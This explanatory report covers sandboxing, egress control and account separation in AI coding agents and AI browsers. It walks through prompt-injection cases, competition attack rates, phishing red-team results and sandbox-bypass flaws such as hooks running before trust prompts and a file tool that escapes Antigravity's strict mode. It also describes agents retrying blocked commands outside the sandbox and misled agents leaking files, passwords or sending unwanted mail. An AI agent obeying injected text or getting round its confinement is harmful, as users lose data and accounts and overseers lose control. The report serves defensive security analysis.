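# Release pressure and sandboxing in shipped AI agent products

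## What is isolation in an AI agent product, and why does it matter at release?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, browse the web or send messages to complete a task. Companies sell agents as coding assistants, as browsers that click and type for the user, and as personal assistants that handle mail and calendars. Isolation is any technical limit on what an agent can reach that holds regardless of the model's output. A vendor can turn isolation on by default, offer it as a setting, or release the product without it and add it later.

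The software around the model runs a loop in which the model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next request. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to an untrusted user of an ordinary computer, and the software around it to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which decides what each program can access.

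### What an agent can reach

Suppose a developer downloads an open-source project and asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the project's README file and some of the source code, runs the tests to see them fail, perhaps installs a missing library, edits a file and runs the tests again. It does most of this by running programs on the developer's own machine. NVIDIA's in-house red team observes in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that coding agents run such programs with the same permissions as the user.

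Unless something stops it, the agent fixing the bug can also open every other file the developer can open and connect to any address on the internet. It can read saved credentials, because many developer tools keep them in ordinary files. *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, lists the usual ones: access keys for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, Git passwords in plain text, tokens for publishing software packages, and private keys. Anyone who has these can reach systems well beyond the developer's laptop. Personal assistants start from a worse position because, as Pirch and colleagues note, they can't do their job without the user's account credentials. An agent that controls the user's everyday browser can use any account logged in there.

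To fix the bug, the agent needs only access to one folder, a way to run the tests and perhaps a connection to the site that hosts the missing library.

### Prompt injection

Wide access matters more because agents don't always do what their users want. Sometimes the model makes a mistake or pursues its goal in a way that nobody thought to forbid. The danger that security researchers discuss most is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in a web page, file or message as an instruction although its user did not write it. The README of the downloaded project could contain such text. The model receives the README and the developer's request in one stream and cannot reliably tell which instructions it should follow. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source assistants and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way.

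Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an AI agent to forward a user's internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, without choosing a particular victim, and wait for agents to summarize it.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In nearly all of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid what had happened from the user. The contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real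 attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks. Several of the models now have successors.

### Training, permission prompts and hard limits

Vendors can lower the odds of a bad action by training the model to ignore instructions that arrive inside files and web pages, and by adding classifiers, smaller programs that scan incoming text or outgoing actions for signs of an attack. The agent can still perform a bad action despite these measures. The weakest of them is a written warning in the agent's instructions. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies such a warning, so text that arrives later can override it.

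Vendors can also use permission prompts, which stop the agent before an action until the user approves or rejects it. Prompts help a developer who can read the command and is paying attention, but people who see many prompts come to approve nearly all of them. A prompt also covers only the command it displays. NVIDIA's team explains that once an approved command starts a second program, the agent's own software can't monitor or control what that program does.

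Isolation limits what an agent can do, regardless of what the model decides or the user approves. If the operating system blocks connections to unknown addresses, it blocks them for every program the agent starts, whether the attempt comes from a malicious instruction in a README or a mistake by the model, and even if the user clicked yes.

### The forms of isolation

The lightest form of isolation is an operating-system sandbox. The operating system lets the agent's commands read or write only listed folders and contact only listed addresses. macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt, and Linux can use a small program called bubblewrap. This kind of sandbox slows commands very little, but it often covers only part of the agent. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the sandbox in its coding agent Claude Code confines shell commands, while several other parts run directly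 on the machine. These include the agent's file-editing tools, its hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments) and its local connectors, which link the agent to other programs, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. Sandboxed programs also share the machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let them escape.

A container gives the agent its own view of the file system, the running programs and the network. The agent can't see the developer's home folder unless somebody attaches it. Anthropic rates the strength of containers as "setup dependent", so a container with the home folder attached and an open network protects less than a well-configured sandbox. Containers also share the host's kernel. A tool called gVisor puts a substitute layer between the container and the kernel, but programs that open and close many files can then run 10 to 200 times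 slower.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Malicious code that compromises this kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and to escape it must also break through the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine. Virtual machines add some overhead, but Firecracker, a stripped-down design, can start one in under 125 milliseconds, and NVIDIA's team judges the overhead to be often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Malicious code can still reach whatever the user shares with the virtual machine, usually the project folder.

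The agent can also run on a computer that the vendor hosts, typically in a virtual machine. It then cannot reach the files on the user's own computer, and the vendor can keep the user's real credentials out of its reach too. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the company's hosted coding sessions do this. The agent holds only a limited credential. A proxy, which is a relay that inspects traffic, checks each request (for instance, that code is going to the agreed branch of the project) and only then attaches the real credential. The copied project and any account the user connects are still exposed. The agent is also less useful, because it cannot work with the programs and databases on the user's computer.

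All four together still cannot prevent some harms. Isolation does not change what the user sends to the model, so the company that runs the model still receives the user's prompts and files. It also cannot protect the work itself. Dziemian and colleagues describe an attack that directs a coding agent to insert a backdoor while it fixes a bug. Isolation does not stop this because the user has allowed the agent to edit that code.

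File limits also fail to keep data in if the network stays open. Project folders often contain passwords and access tokens. If a sandbox lets the agent write only inside the project folder but connect anywhere, the agent can read one of these and send it out without breaking any rule. Anthropic warns that any setup that allows outgoing traffic can leak whatever the agent can read. Egress control addresses this by limiting which outside addresses or services the agent can send data to. It also needs file limits to work. NVIDIA's team counts both among its mandatory controls because an agent that can rewrite the user's startup files can plant a command that later runs outside the sandbox. Even with a short list of approved addresses, data can leak if one of them accepts uploads from anybody, as Anthropic found with its own service.

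### Anthropic's case for isolation

The fullest argument for isolation from a vendor is Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). It divides the risk of an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do. Better models have reduced the chance, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Anthropic concludes that engineers should first limit the damage with hard boundaries, then steer the model's behavior.

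The company's own figures for model-level defences were good. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier failures, the success rate was 5 to 6%. If the single-attempt rate held outside the test, a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes read by agents would still succeed against about one agent.

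In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, an Anthropic researcher used phishing to trick an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Anthropic reports that Claude leaked the data in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt. The model's defences look for instructions that the user did not give, but here the user had given them, so a classifier had nothing unusual to catch. Only a limit on file access or outgoing traffic would have prevented the leak. Because every run used the same prompt, the result doesn't show how often phishing works in general. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. That seems right, and it is a reason to restrict contractors' access as well.

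Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection, so one could object that the argument for isolation will soon expire. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% after 100. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* later reported that Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By September 2026, on a newer Gray Swan test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.1% of single attempts and 1.0% of cases after 15. Progress has been less even elsewhere. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the strongest GPT-5.6 model's attack success rates as about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% for attacks hidden in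 content that an agent processes.

These rates depend on the attacker. In the same September document, Anthropic published results against a stronger automated attacker in coding tasks. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1, and in 12.80% when Anthropic switched on probes that inspect incoming text. For Opus 5, which had a clean record in the browser tests, the figures were 90.93% and 18.21%. Anthropic reasonably calls this a stress test, since the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 tries at each. All the successes against Fable 5.1 also came through an older model that handles requests a safety classifier has blocked. But a model can look nearly immune in one test and fail most of the time in another, and a vendor does not know before release which attacker its users will meet. The best reason to isolate even a very good model is that a blocked connection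 does not depend on guessing the attacker correctly.

### Why the default is a release decision

An agent can offer excellent isolation and still run without it on most machines if the isolation is off by default. An opt-in protection reaches only the people who have heard of it, want it and manage to set it up. Setup can be hard, and most people who install an assistant have neither the knowledge nor the time for it. For example, Anthropic offers a separate sandbox that encloses the whole of Claude Code and starts with the network closed and almost all folders locked. Before the agent can do anything useful, the developer has to list the folders it may change and the addresses it may contact, and on Linux also has to install supporting packages. Pirch and colleagues similarly found that running the assistants they tested securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

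Most users will run the isolation settings that a product has by default at launch, and those settings get harder to change the longer people use it. Users write scripts that depend on unrestricted downloads and leave the agent working overnight. Other developers build connectors that depend on a local database. If the vendor later closes the network or locks the folders, all of these stop working at once, and users see the security improvement as a fault in the product.

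Anthropic ran into a version of this problem even with Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant for office work whose first version ran inside a virtual machine. Local connectors inside the virtual machine broke when it updated, and those that had to communicate with other programs on the computer could not work there, so Anthropic moved the local connectors outside. Pirch and colleagues describe how some developers wrap an existing agent in a secure environment instead of rebuilding it, on the view that retrofitting security into the agent itself is "difficult and error-prone". Developers have less time for either approach when an agent becomes popular. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025, had more than 360,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026.

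Many agents are released as a "beta" or "research preview". Neither term has a fixed technical meaning, but vendors use both to warn users to expect defects and changes, and to put a product into real use before calling it finished. Anthropic's whole-agent sandbox is itself a "beta research preview", and the company uses the phrase to warn that the format of the configuration file may change. These labels do not restrict what a product can reach, so an agent in preview that runs with its user's permissions can open the same files and use the same credentials as a finished one.

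## What isolation did coding agents have at launch, and what was added later?

Coding agents launched with different protections for the developer's machine. OpenAI built Codex CLI, a terminal agent, around a sandbox. Anthropic launched Claude Code with permission prompts and later added a sandbox that users have to turn on. The code editors Cursor and Zed added sandboxes for their built-in agents after launch, then made them the default. Google offered an optional sandbox in its terminal agent, Gemini CLI, then launched the Antigravity editor, which relied on the model to determine which commands were safe to run.

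The table covers these six products but not GitHub Copilot's agents. Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) is a Linux environment inside Windows, and WSL2 is its current version. A sandbox that needs WSL does not isolate commands that run directly on Windows.

| Agent | Launch | Protection at launch | When a sandbox arrived | Systems covered | Latest documented default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's agent | November 2024 | User approval or a list of allowed commands | October 29, 2025 on macOS; Linux and Windows by February 2026 | macOS, Linux, WSL2 | On for commands that can run in it (November 2026) |
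| Claude Code | February 2025 | Permission prompts | October 20, 2025 | macOS, Linux, WSL2 | Off (October 2026) |
| Codex CLI | April 2025 | Presets that correspond to today's sandbox modes | In early versions; Windows code in October 2025 | macOS, Linux, Windows | On, with the network off (June 2026) |
| Zed's agent | May 2025 | Permission rules | About late July 2026 | macOS, Linux, WSL | On (since version 1.14) |
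| Gemini CLI | June 2025 | Unclear | Optional; no date in Google's guide | macOS, Linux, Windows | User turns it on; unclear for single tools |
| Antigravity | November 2025 | Model judged which commands were safe | By January 2026 | macOS first | Off when introduced |

### Codex CLI

By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine, but it can write only in the project folder and cannot use the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers behind this. The sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask the user for approval. With the default settings, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but asks before writing elsewhere or connecting to the internet.

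Codex seems to have worked roughly this way from its first months. Early versions had three presets, named suggest, auto-edit and full-auto. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*, maps the first to today's read-only sandbox and the other two to the sandbox that allows writing in the project folder. Because this mapping was made later, it doesn't prove that every preset had an enforced sandbox on every operating system at launch. The evidence for November 2025 is better. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found limits enforced by the operating system on both macOS and Linux, with no outgoing network access by default.

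Codex was designed around a sandbox, but its Windows version still had none when David Wiesen joined the team in September 2025. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that users there had two poor choices. They could approve nearly every command, including commands that only read a file, or switch to a mode that ran everything without approval or restrictions.

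Part of the delay was technical. macOS and Linux come with tools that can confine an arbitrary command and everything it starts, but Wiesen found no equivalent in Windows. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits apps whose exact needs are known in advance, whereas a coding agent starts shells, Git, Python and whatever else the task requires. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have cut the agent off from the developer's own files and tools, and Windows Home editions do not include it. A third mechanism stops low-trust programs from changing files with a higher trust label. To use it, OpenAI would have had to label the developer's whole project as low-trust, which would have let any other low-trust program on the machine write there too.

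OpenAI therefore built its own Windows sandbox. The change record attached to *Sandbox & approvals* (2025) shows engineers adding the code on October 30, 2025. In the first design Wiesen describes, they created a Windows identity that belonged to no real user and let it change only the project folder and any other folders the user had listed. Windows checked every write twice, once against the real user's permissions and once against a short list that included the created identity.

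Restricting network access was harder, because OpenAI wanted to avoid asking for administrator rights and could not add firewall rules without them. The first version changed settings so that common tools such as Git would fail to connect. A program that ignored those settings could still reach the network, and Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". The second design asks for administrator rights once, during setup. It creates two extra Windows accounts for the agent's commands, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. OpenAI now recommends the second design and keeps the first as a fallback.

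### Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 with what it later called "the simplest possible defense". Claude could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write, run a command or use the network. The company reasoned that typical users could judge these requests because they were developers who could read a shell command and already installed software from untrusted sources several times a week.

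Within weeks of launching Claude Code, Anthropic noticed that users had stopped paying attention to the approval prompts. It released a sandbox on October 20, 2025, about eight months after the launch, and users had to turn it on with a command. With the sandbox on, shell commands can write only in the project folder and a few other permitted places, and a connection to a new address needs approval. Anthropic also published the sandbox's code and encouraged other companies to use it in their agents.

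Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October 2026, a year after it arrived. One plausible reason, based on Anthropic's documentation, is that some developer tools can't work inside it. Users can list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. Claude may also retry a failed command without the sandbox, and depending on the user's settings, the user, a classifier or nobody reviews the retry. On Windows, there is no sandbox without WSL2. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, although an administrator can make it refuse to start. A developer who turned the sandbox on but never checked that it was running could therefore be working without it.

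Three early flaws in Claude Code arose because a protection took effect too late. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Projects can carry their own settings, including hooks that run automatically, and Claude Code read those settings during startup, before it asked the question. A stranger's project could therefore run code on the developer's machine before the developer had agreed to trust it.

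Anthropic received reports of these and other vulnerabilities between mid-2025 and January 2026. It fixed all three flaws by making the agent wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration. The company now advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. The optional sandbox would not have stopped a malicious hook, because it does not cover hooks.

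In the sandbox settings, a user can forbid Claude to retry blocked commands outside the sandbox. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could override that choice.

### Cursor

Cursor added a default sandbox to its agent almost a year after launch. Until then, users could approve commands one at a time or keep a list of commands that the agent could run without asking. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that these lists tended to be too broad. A developer might add a harmless-looking command for finding files and give the agent more power than intended. Cursor considered much finer-grained lists but chose a sandbox instead.

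That was probably the right decision. Zed had offered detailed command rules for some time, and later explained that they cannot replace a sandbox because they match the text of a command, and there are endless ways to write a command with the same effect. The rules help when a well-behaved agent makes mistakes, but they fail quickly against an attacker.

Cursor introduced its sandbox as a beta in version 1.7. Version 2.0 made it the default on macOS, according to Cursor's release notes, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*. That version came out on October 29, 2025, according to 2236-io's *Cursor 2.0 Launches with Composer Model and Multi-Agent Architecture* (2026). Commands not on the user's allowlist then ran with write access to the project folder and no internet connection. The change applied only to individual subscribers at first, and Cursor still relied on the allowlist for models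 that did not support sandboxing.

Cursor's sandbox covered macOS, Linux and Windows by February 18, 2026, when the company published an account of how its engineers built it. On Windows, the sandbox relied on WSL2. Cursor was working on better native support, according to *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Plushcap's summary of that account.

Cursor's sandbox originally blocked all internet access. Version 2.5 let common tasks such as downloading packages work without extra setup, according to its release notes, *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*. The current default, described in Cursor's *Run Modes*, allows connections to dozens of built-in addresses for code hosting, package downloads and cloud storage. This spares users a lot of configuration but weakens the sandbox's control over outbound traffic.

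The second change was to who decides when a command may leave the sandbox. In version 2.0, the user had to approve this. On May 29, 2026, Cursor made a mode called Auto-review its recommended default. Commands on the user's list of allowed commands run immediately, and others run in the sandbox if they can. A small model reviews the rest, including retries of commands the sandbox blocked. A week earlier, Cursor had stopped offering new users the option to approve every action, although they can get the same effect by leaving the list empty.

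Cursor warns that this reviewing model can make mistakes in both directions. Anthropic reports that its own approval classifier in Claude Code catches about 83% of "overeager" actions before they run, though the two systems may differ a good deal.

### Zed

In December 2025, Zed's developers added a smaller protection than a sandbox, a check on whether the user trusts a project (Zed, 2025). The same kind of control had failed in Claude Code. They later added a sandbox in version 1.14, on by default for all users. That version probably came out around the end of July 2026, since Zed releases new versions weekly and Zed's *Releases* (2026) dates version 1.26.1 to October 21, 2026.

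By default, the sandbox stops the agent's commands from writing outside the project and from using the network. The agent can request more access but must give a reason that the user can read. Even with a request, it can't write from inside the sandbox to the .git folder, where the version-control program Git keeps its records, because it could leave a script there that Git would later run outside the sandbox. OpenAI makes the same folder read-only in Codex, and Cursor protects the most sensitive parts of it.

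Even so, Zed's *Sandboxing* lists many things the sandbox does not cover. The sandbox confines terminal commands and web requests made by Zed's own agent, but not the agent's file-editing tool, its connectors or other companies' agents running inside Zed. The agent can also edit a project file that the developer later runs in an ordinary terminal, with full permissions.

Even when sandboxing is on by default, some users don't have a working sandbox. On Linux, Zed may run a command without a sandbox and show a warning if the program needed for sandboxing is missing. On Windows, commands run outside WSL are not sandboxed.

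### Gemini CLI

Google launched Gemini CLI in June 2025, according to the tool directory Amplifying. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes the widest choice of isolation methods among the six products. Users can pick Apple's Seatbelt, ordinary containers, a full Linux system in a container, a native Windows sandbox, or gVisor, which Google calls the strongest. They enable any of these with a command-line flag or a setting.

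Gemini CLI's standard macOS sandbox profile is fairly weak. It restricts where commands can write but lets them read widely and use the network. Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Zed also let commands read most of the disk by default, including saved passwords, but they limit network access. With Gemini CLI's standard profile, a command can still read a developer's credentials and send them over the network even when the sandbox is on. Google offers stricter profiles, but developers have to select them.

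Google's Gemini CLI has a native Windows sandbox that labels the files it needs to change as low-trust, a mechanism OpenAI had rejected as too risky for a developer's real project. Google warns that the labels remain after the session ends and explains how to remove them by hand.

Gemini CLI's current sandboxing default is unclear. Google's guide begins with instructions for enabling sandboxing, but it later describes a newer form that confines individual tools and gives instructions only for turning that off. This suggests the newer form is on by default, but Google doesn't say so.

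The question no longer applies to many people, because Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to free users and individual subscribers on June 18, 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Google directed them to its Antigravity products, which include a terminal agent, Antigravity CLI. That agent became available on May 19, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026).

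### Antigravity

Google launched the Antigravity editor in November 2025. It was based on Windsurf, an AI code editor whose code Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. The researcher who writes the security blog Embrace The Red had reported vulnerabilities to Windsurf in May 2025, before the deal. After Antigravity launched, the researcher checked whether it had the same vulnerabilities.

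Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five weaknesses in Antigravity. The agent could open web addresses without asking, and the editor loaded images from outside servers. Both flaws came directly from Windsurf, and either one let a manipulated agent send out private files. Antigravity also had no approval step for actions through connectors, and its models followed instructions written in characters that people cannot see. The researcher had first reported that last problem to Google in the days of Bard, the company's earlier chatbot.

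The fifth weakness was that Antigravity, by default, let the model decide whether a command was safe enough to run without asking the user. In an attack, this was the same model that had just read the attacker's text. The models often refused plainly malicious commands, but the researcher still got Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to run code from the internet inside Antigravity.

Researchers began reporting issues to Google in the week of the launch. In response, Google published a page of known issues and said its team was working on fixes. Users who found the page could learn what was wrong, but the defaults did not change until the fixes came.

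Google shipped Antigravity with weaknesses that a researcher had reported six months earlier. The researcher, who stresses being an outsider, offered a "personal guess" that the release had caught Google's security team a bit off guard. Alternatively, Google might have known about the weaknesses and considered them acceptable at launch. It is less likely that nobody at Google could have known, because the researcher had published write-ups of the Windsurf problems in August 2025, three months before Antigravity appeared.

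Google soon began adding isolation to Antigravity. *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*, by DeepakNess, describes a sandbox for terminal commands that was off by default and came to macOS first, with Linux to follow. Google also offered a stricter mode that ran all commands in a sandbox, limited network access and blocked writing outside the project folder.

The security company Pillar Security found that one of Antigravity's built-in file-search tools ran before the stricter mode applied any of its limits, so users who had chosen this mode, Google's highest security setting, were still exposed. According to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*, Pillar reported the flaw on January 6, 2026, and Google patched it on February 28 and paid a reward. The Hacker News dates Pillar's report to January 7.

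Some users had the opposite problem, a sandbox that kept the agent from working. A Windows user reported on Google's developer forum that Antigravity, after an update, tried to start Apple's sandbox program, which does not exist on Windows. Every command the agent ran then failed.

### How long the sandboxes took

Anthropic took about eight months from launch to offer a sandbox, and Cursor took about eleven to make one the default on macOS. Zed took more than fourteen months, but it turned the sandbox on for everyone in a single release. Google had a strict mode in Antigravity within two months. Comparing these times alone is misleading, because Zed's users got the protection without doing anything, while Antigravity's users had to find a setting.

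Three of the dates fall within ten days of each other. Anthropic announced its sandbox on October 20, 2025, Cursor released version 2.0 on October 29, and OpenAI's engineers added their Windows code on October 30. The companies may have been watching one another, or they may have run into approval fatigue at about the same time, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

Technical difficulty explains the delays on Windows much better than those on macOS. OpenAI had to build a Windows sandbox from parts that Microsoft had designed for other purposes, and Anthropic, Cursor and Zed still depend on WSL there. On macOS, the main component, Seatbelt, already existed, and Cursor points out that Chrome's sandbox also uses it. Anthropic and Cursor still had to make Seatbelt work with developers' tools.

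Launch-day defaults are harder to establish than later ones because vendors usually revise their documentation to describe the current product. Codex CLI's first settings on each operating system and Gemini CLI's original default are therefore somewhat uncertain. For Antigravity, the current state of the sandbox is uncertain, because DeepakNess described it when it had only just reached macOS. Cursor's documentation ends with a dated list of changes to its run modes, which makes its earlier defaults easier to check.

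## How were AI browsers separated from their users' accounts at launch?

The sandboxes added to coding agents limit access to files and the network. They would do little to contain an agent in a web browser, which needs the web to be useful and can do the most damage there, in the user's mail, bank and shopping accounts. The main question for an AI browser is whether the agent works with the user's existing logins or starts without them.

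Perplexity's Comet launched with its agent inside the user's logged-in browser. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas offered a mode in which the agent worked without the user's logins. Google limited which sites Chrome's agent could work on but kept it in the user's own browser. Brave gave its agent a separate profile with its own cookies, history and saved data.

| Product | First release | User's existing logins | Separation |
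|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and ChatGPT agent | January and July 2025 | Out of reach | Browser on OpenAI's computers |
| Comet | July 2025 | Within reach | None known at launch; barrier to local files by February 2026 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | October 2025 | Within reach in logged-in mode | Logged-out mode; no access to local files |
| Chrome's Auto Browse | January 2026 | Within reach on sites judged relevant | Limits on sites, in the user's own profile |
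| Brave's AI browsing | December 2025, as a test | Out of reach | Separate profile; whole feature off by default |

### Why a browser's own rules don't restrain an agent

When a user logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests so that the site recognizes the user. One browser can hold cookies for a bank, a mail service and an employer at the same time. The same-origin policy keeps websites from exploiting this. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) explains that if a user has a malicious site open beside a bank's, the browser will stop the malicious site from reading or changing the bank's page.

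The same-origin policy restricts the code in web pages, but it doesn't restrict an agent. An agent can read one site, then open another and click there, and the second site treats those clicks as the user's own. If text on the first site misleads the agent, whoever wrote that text gains access that the browser would have denied to the site itself. Browser makers have strengthened the policy over decades, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in this situation it is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

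The security firm Trail of Bits found the same weakness in several AI browsers that it did not name. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) traces the weakness to inadequate isolation, particularly to agents that automatically reuse the user's cookies. The firm adds that many of these browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches.

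### Comet

Perplexity launched Comet on July 9, 2025, for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Comet's assistant could send email and buy products for the user, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month*.

Brave reported a vulnerability in Comet to Perplexity on July 25, sixteen days after the browser's launch. Brave's researchers had been comparing rival products with an agent that Brave was developing. Their paper, *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib), describes two separations that Comet lacked. Comet passed a page's text to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request. And even when a user asked only for a summary, the assistant could act in every account where the user was logged in.

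No vendor has fully solved the first problem, but the second was a design choice. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs to be able to read and send email to summarize a Reddit discussion.

Perplexity acknowledged the report on July 27 and made an initial fix, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. On August 13 the vulnerability appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its account on August 20. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still had not fully prevented this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

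On October 1, Brave reported that Comet also failed to separate the user's question from text inside screenshots. The next day, Perplexity made Comet free for everyone, according to the news site PPC Land. Perplexity had known about the underlying weakness since July, although one day was too short to act on the new report and it had presumably already set the release date. Chaikin and Sahib published the finding on October 21 in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, which listed no fix.

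Comet also didn't separate its agent from the user's own disk. Ordinary browsers can display files stored on the computer, which is fairly harmless while only the user can ask for them. Comet's agent inherited this ability. The security company Zenity reported the problem on October 22, 2025, and Perplexity rated it critical. Perplexity's first patch, in January 2026, also proved incomplete, according to TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files*. Perplexity then changed the browser's code to block the agent from accessing local file addresses. On February 13, 2026, almost four months after the report, Zenity's researchers confirmed that this worked, according to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*.

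That barrier holds even if the model is completely misled, but it covers only files. In its March 3 announcement, Zenity (2026) also described how a misled agent could take passwords from the user's password manager, 1Password, during a logged-in session. 1Password confirmed that the cause lay in Comet, not in its own product. Perplexity fixed the browser before Zenity published.

### ChatGPT Atlas

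OpenAI launched Atlas for macOS on October 21, 2025, the day Brave published its second set of findings. Its agent was available as a preview to paying users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access other apps or files on the computer. Comet did not have a barrier to local files until 2026.

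OpenAI gave Atlas users more control over the agent's access to their accounts. In logged-out mode, the agent did not use existing cookies and could log in to an account only with the user's specific approval. In logged-in mode, it could act as the user on any site where the user was logged in. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) quotes a launch-day message in Atlas warning users that attackers might break its safeguards and act as them on those sites.

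It is unclear whether new users started in logged-in or logged-out mode on launch day. OpenAI wrote, as Willison recorded it, that users "can also choose" logged-out mode, which sounds like an option that most people would never turn on. But when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Atlas in January and February 2026, they had to switch the agent to logged-in mode before it could see personalized pages, so at least by then, the agent they tested started without the user's logins. The setting persisted, so a user who needed an account for one task would also expose it during later ones.

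Atlas also had a supervised Watch Mode that users did not have to turn on. On sensitive sites such as banks, the agent was supposed to pause whenever the user moved to another tab. The day after the launch, Willison (2025) reported in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that the agent kept working on both GitHub and an online bank's site after Willison switched to another application. Two sites are too few to show whether the feature was broken or just covered a short list of sites. Even if Watch Mode works perfectly, it relies on the user to notice a bad action in time.

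OpenAI wrote at launch that its safeguards would not stop every attack, and a day later its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Stuckey recommended logged-out mode for any task that didn't need an account, and logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison objected that this leaves security decisions to users, who are badly placed to make them. The advice is also hard to follow for someone who wants an agent to handle their email, because the task requires logging in and an inbox is full of text from strangers.

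On December 22, 2025, OpenAI described a security update in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*. The company had trained a model to attack its browser agent. The attacking model proposed an injection, a simulator returned the agent's likely reasoning and actions, and the attacking model used that output to improve its next attempt. The attacking model found a new class of attacks. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

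OpenAI responded by training the agent to resist these attacks. It gave the new model to all Atlas users and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. It also wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and repeated its advice to use logged-out mode where possible.

If OpenAI is right about that, the case for separation gets stronger, yet the December update mostly aimed to make attacks less likely to succeed. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, said that users were delegating authority to a system designed without "strong isolation or a clear permission model". His criticism fairly describes the agent's access to accounts in logged-in mode, but it is a little unfair to Atlas as a whole because the browser's limits on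 files and extensions were real isolation.

A few weeks after the update, Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that Atlas's agent could still carry data from one website to another, and that nothing else in the browser kept the two sites apart once the agent followed a page's instructions. They were testing the boundary between sites and did not try to develop a sophisticated injection, so their result doesn't measure how well OpenAI's new training worked.

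OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, less than ten months after its launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the closure to a product reorganization rather than a retreat from AI browsing. OpenAI moved the agent's work to its ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

### Browsers hosted by the vendor

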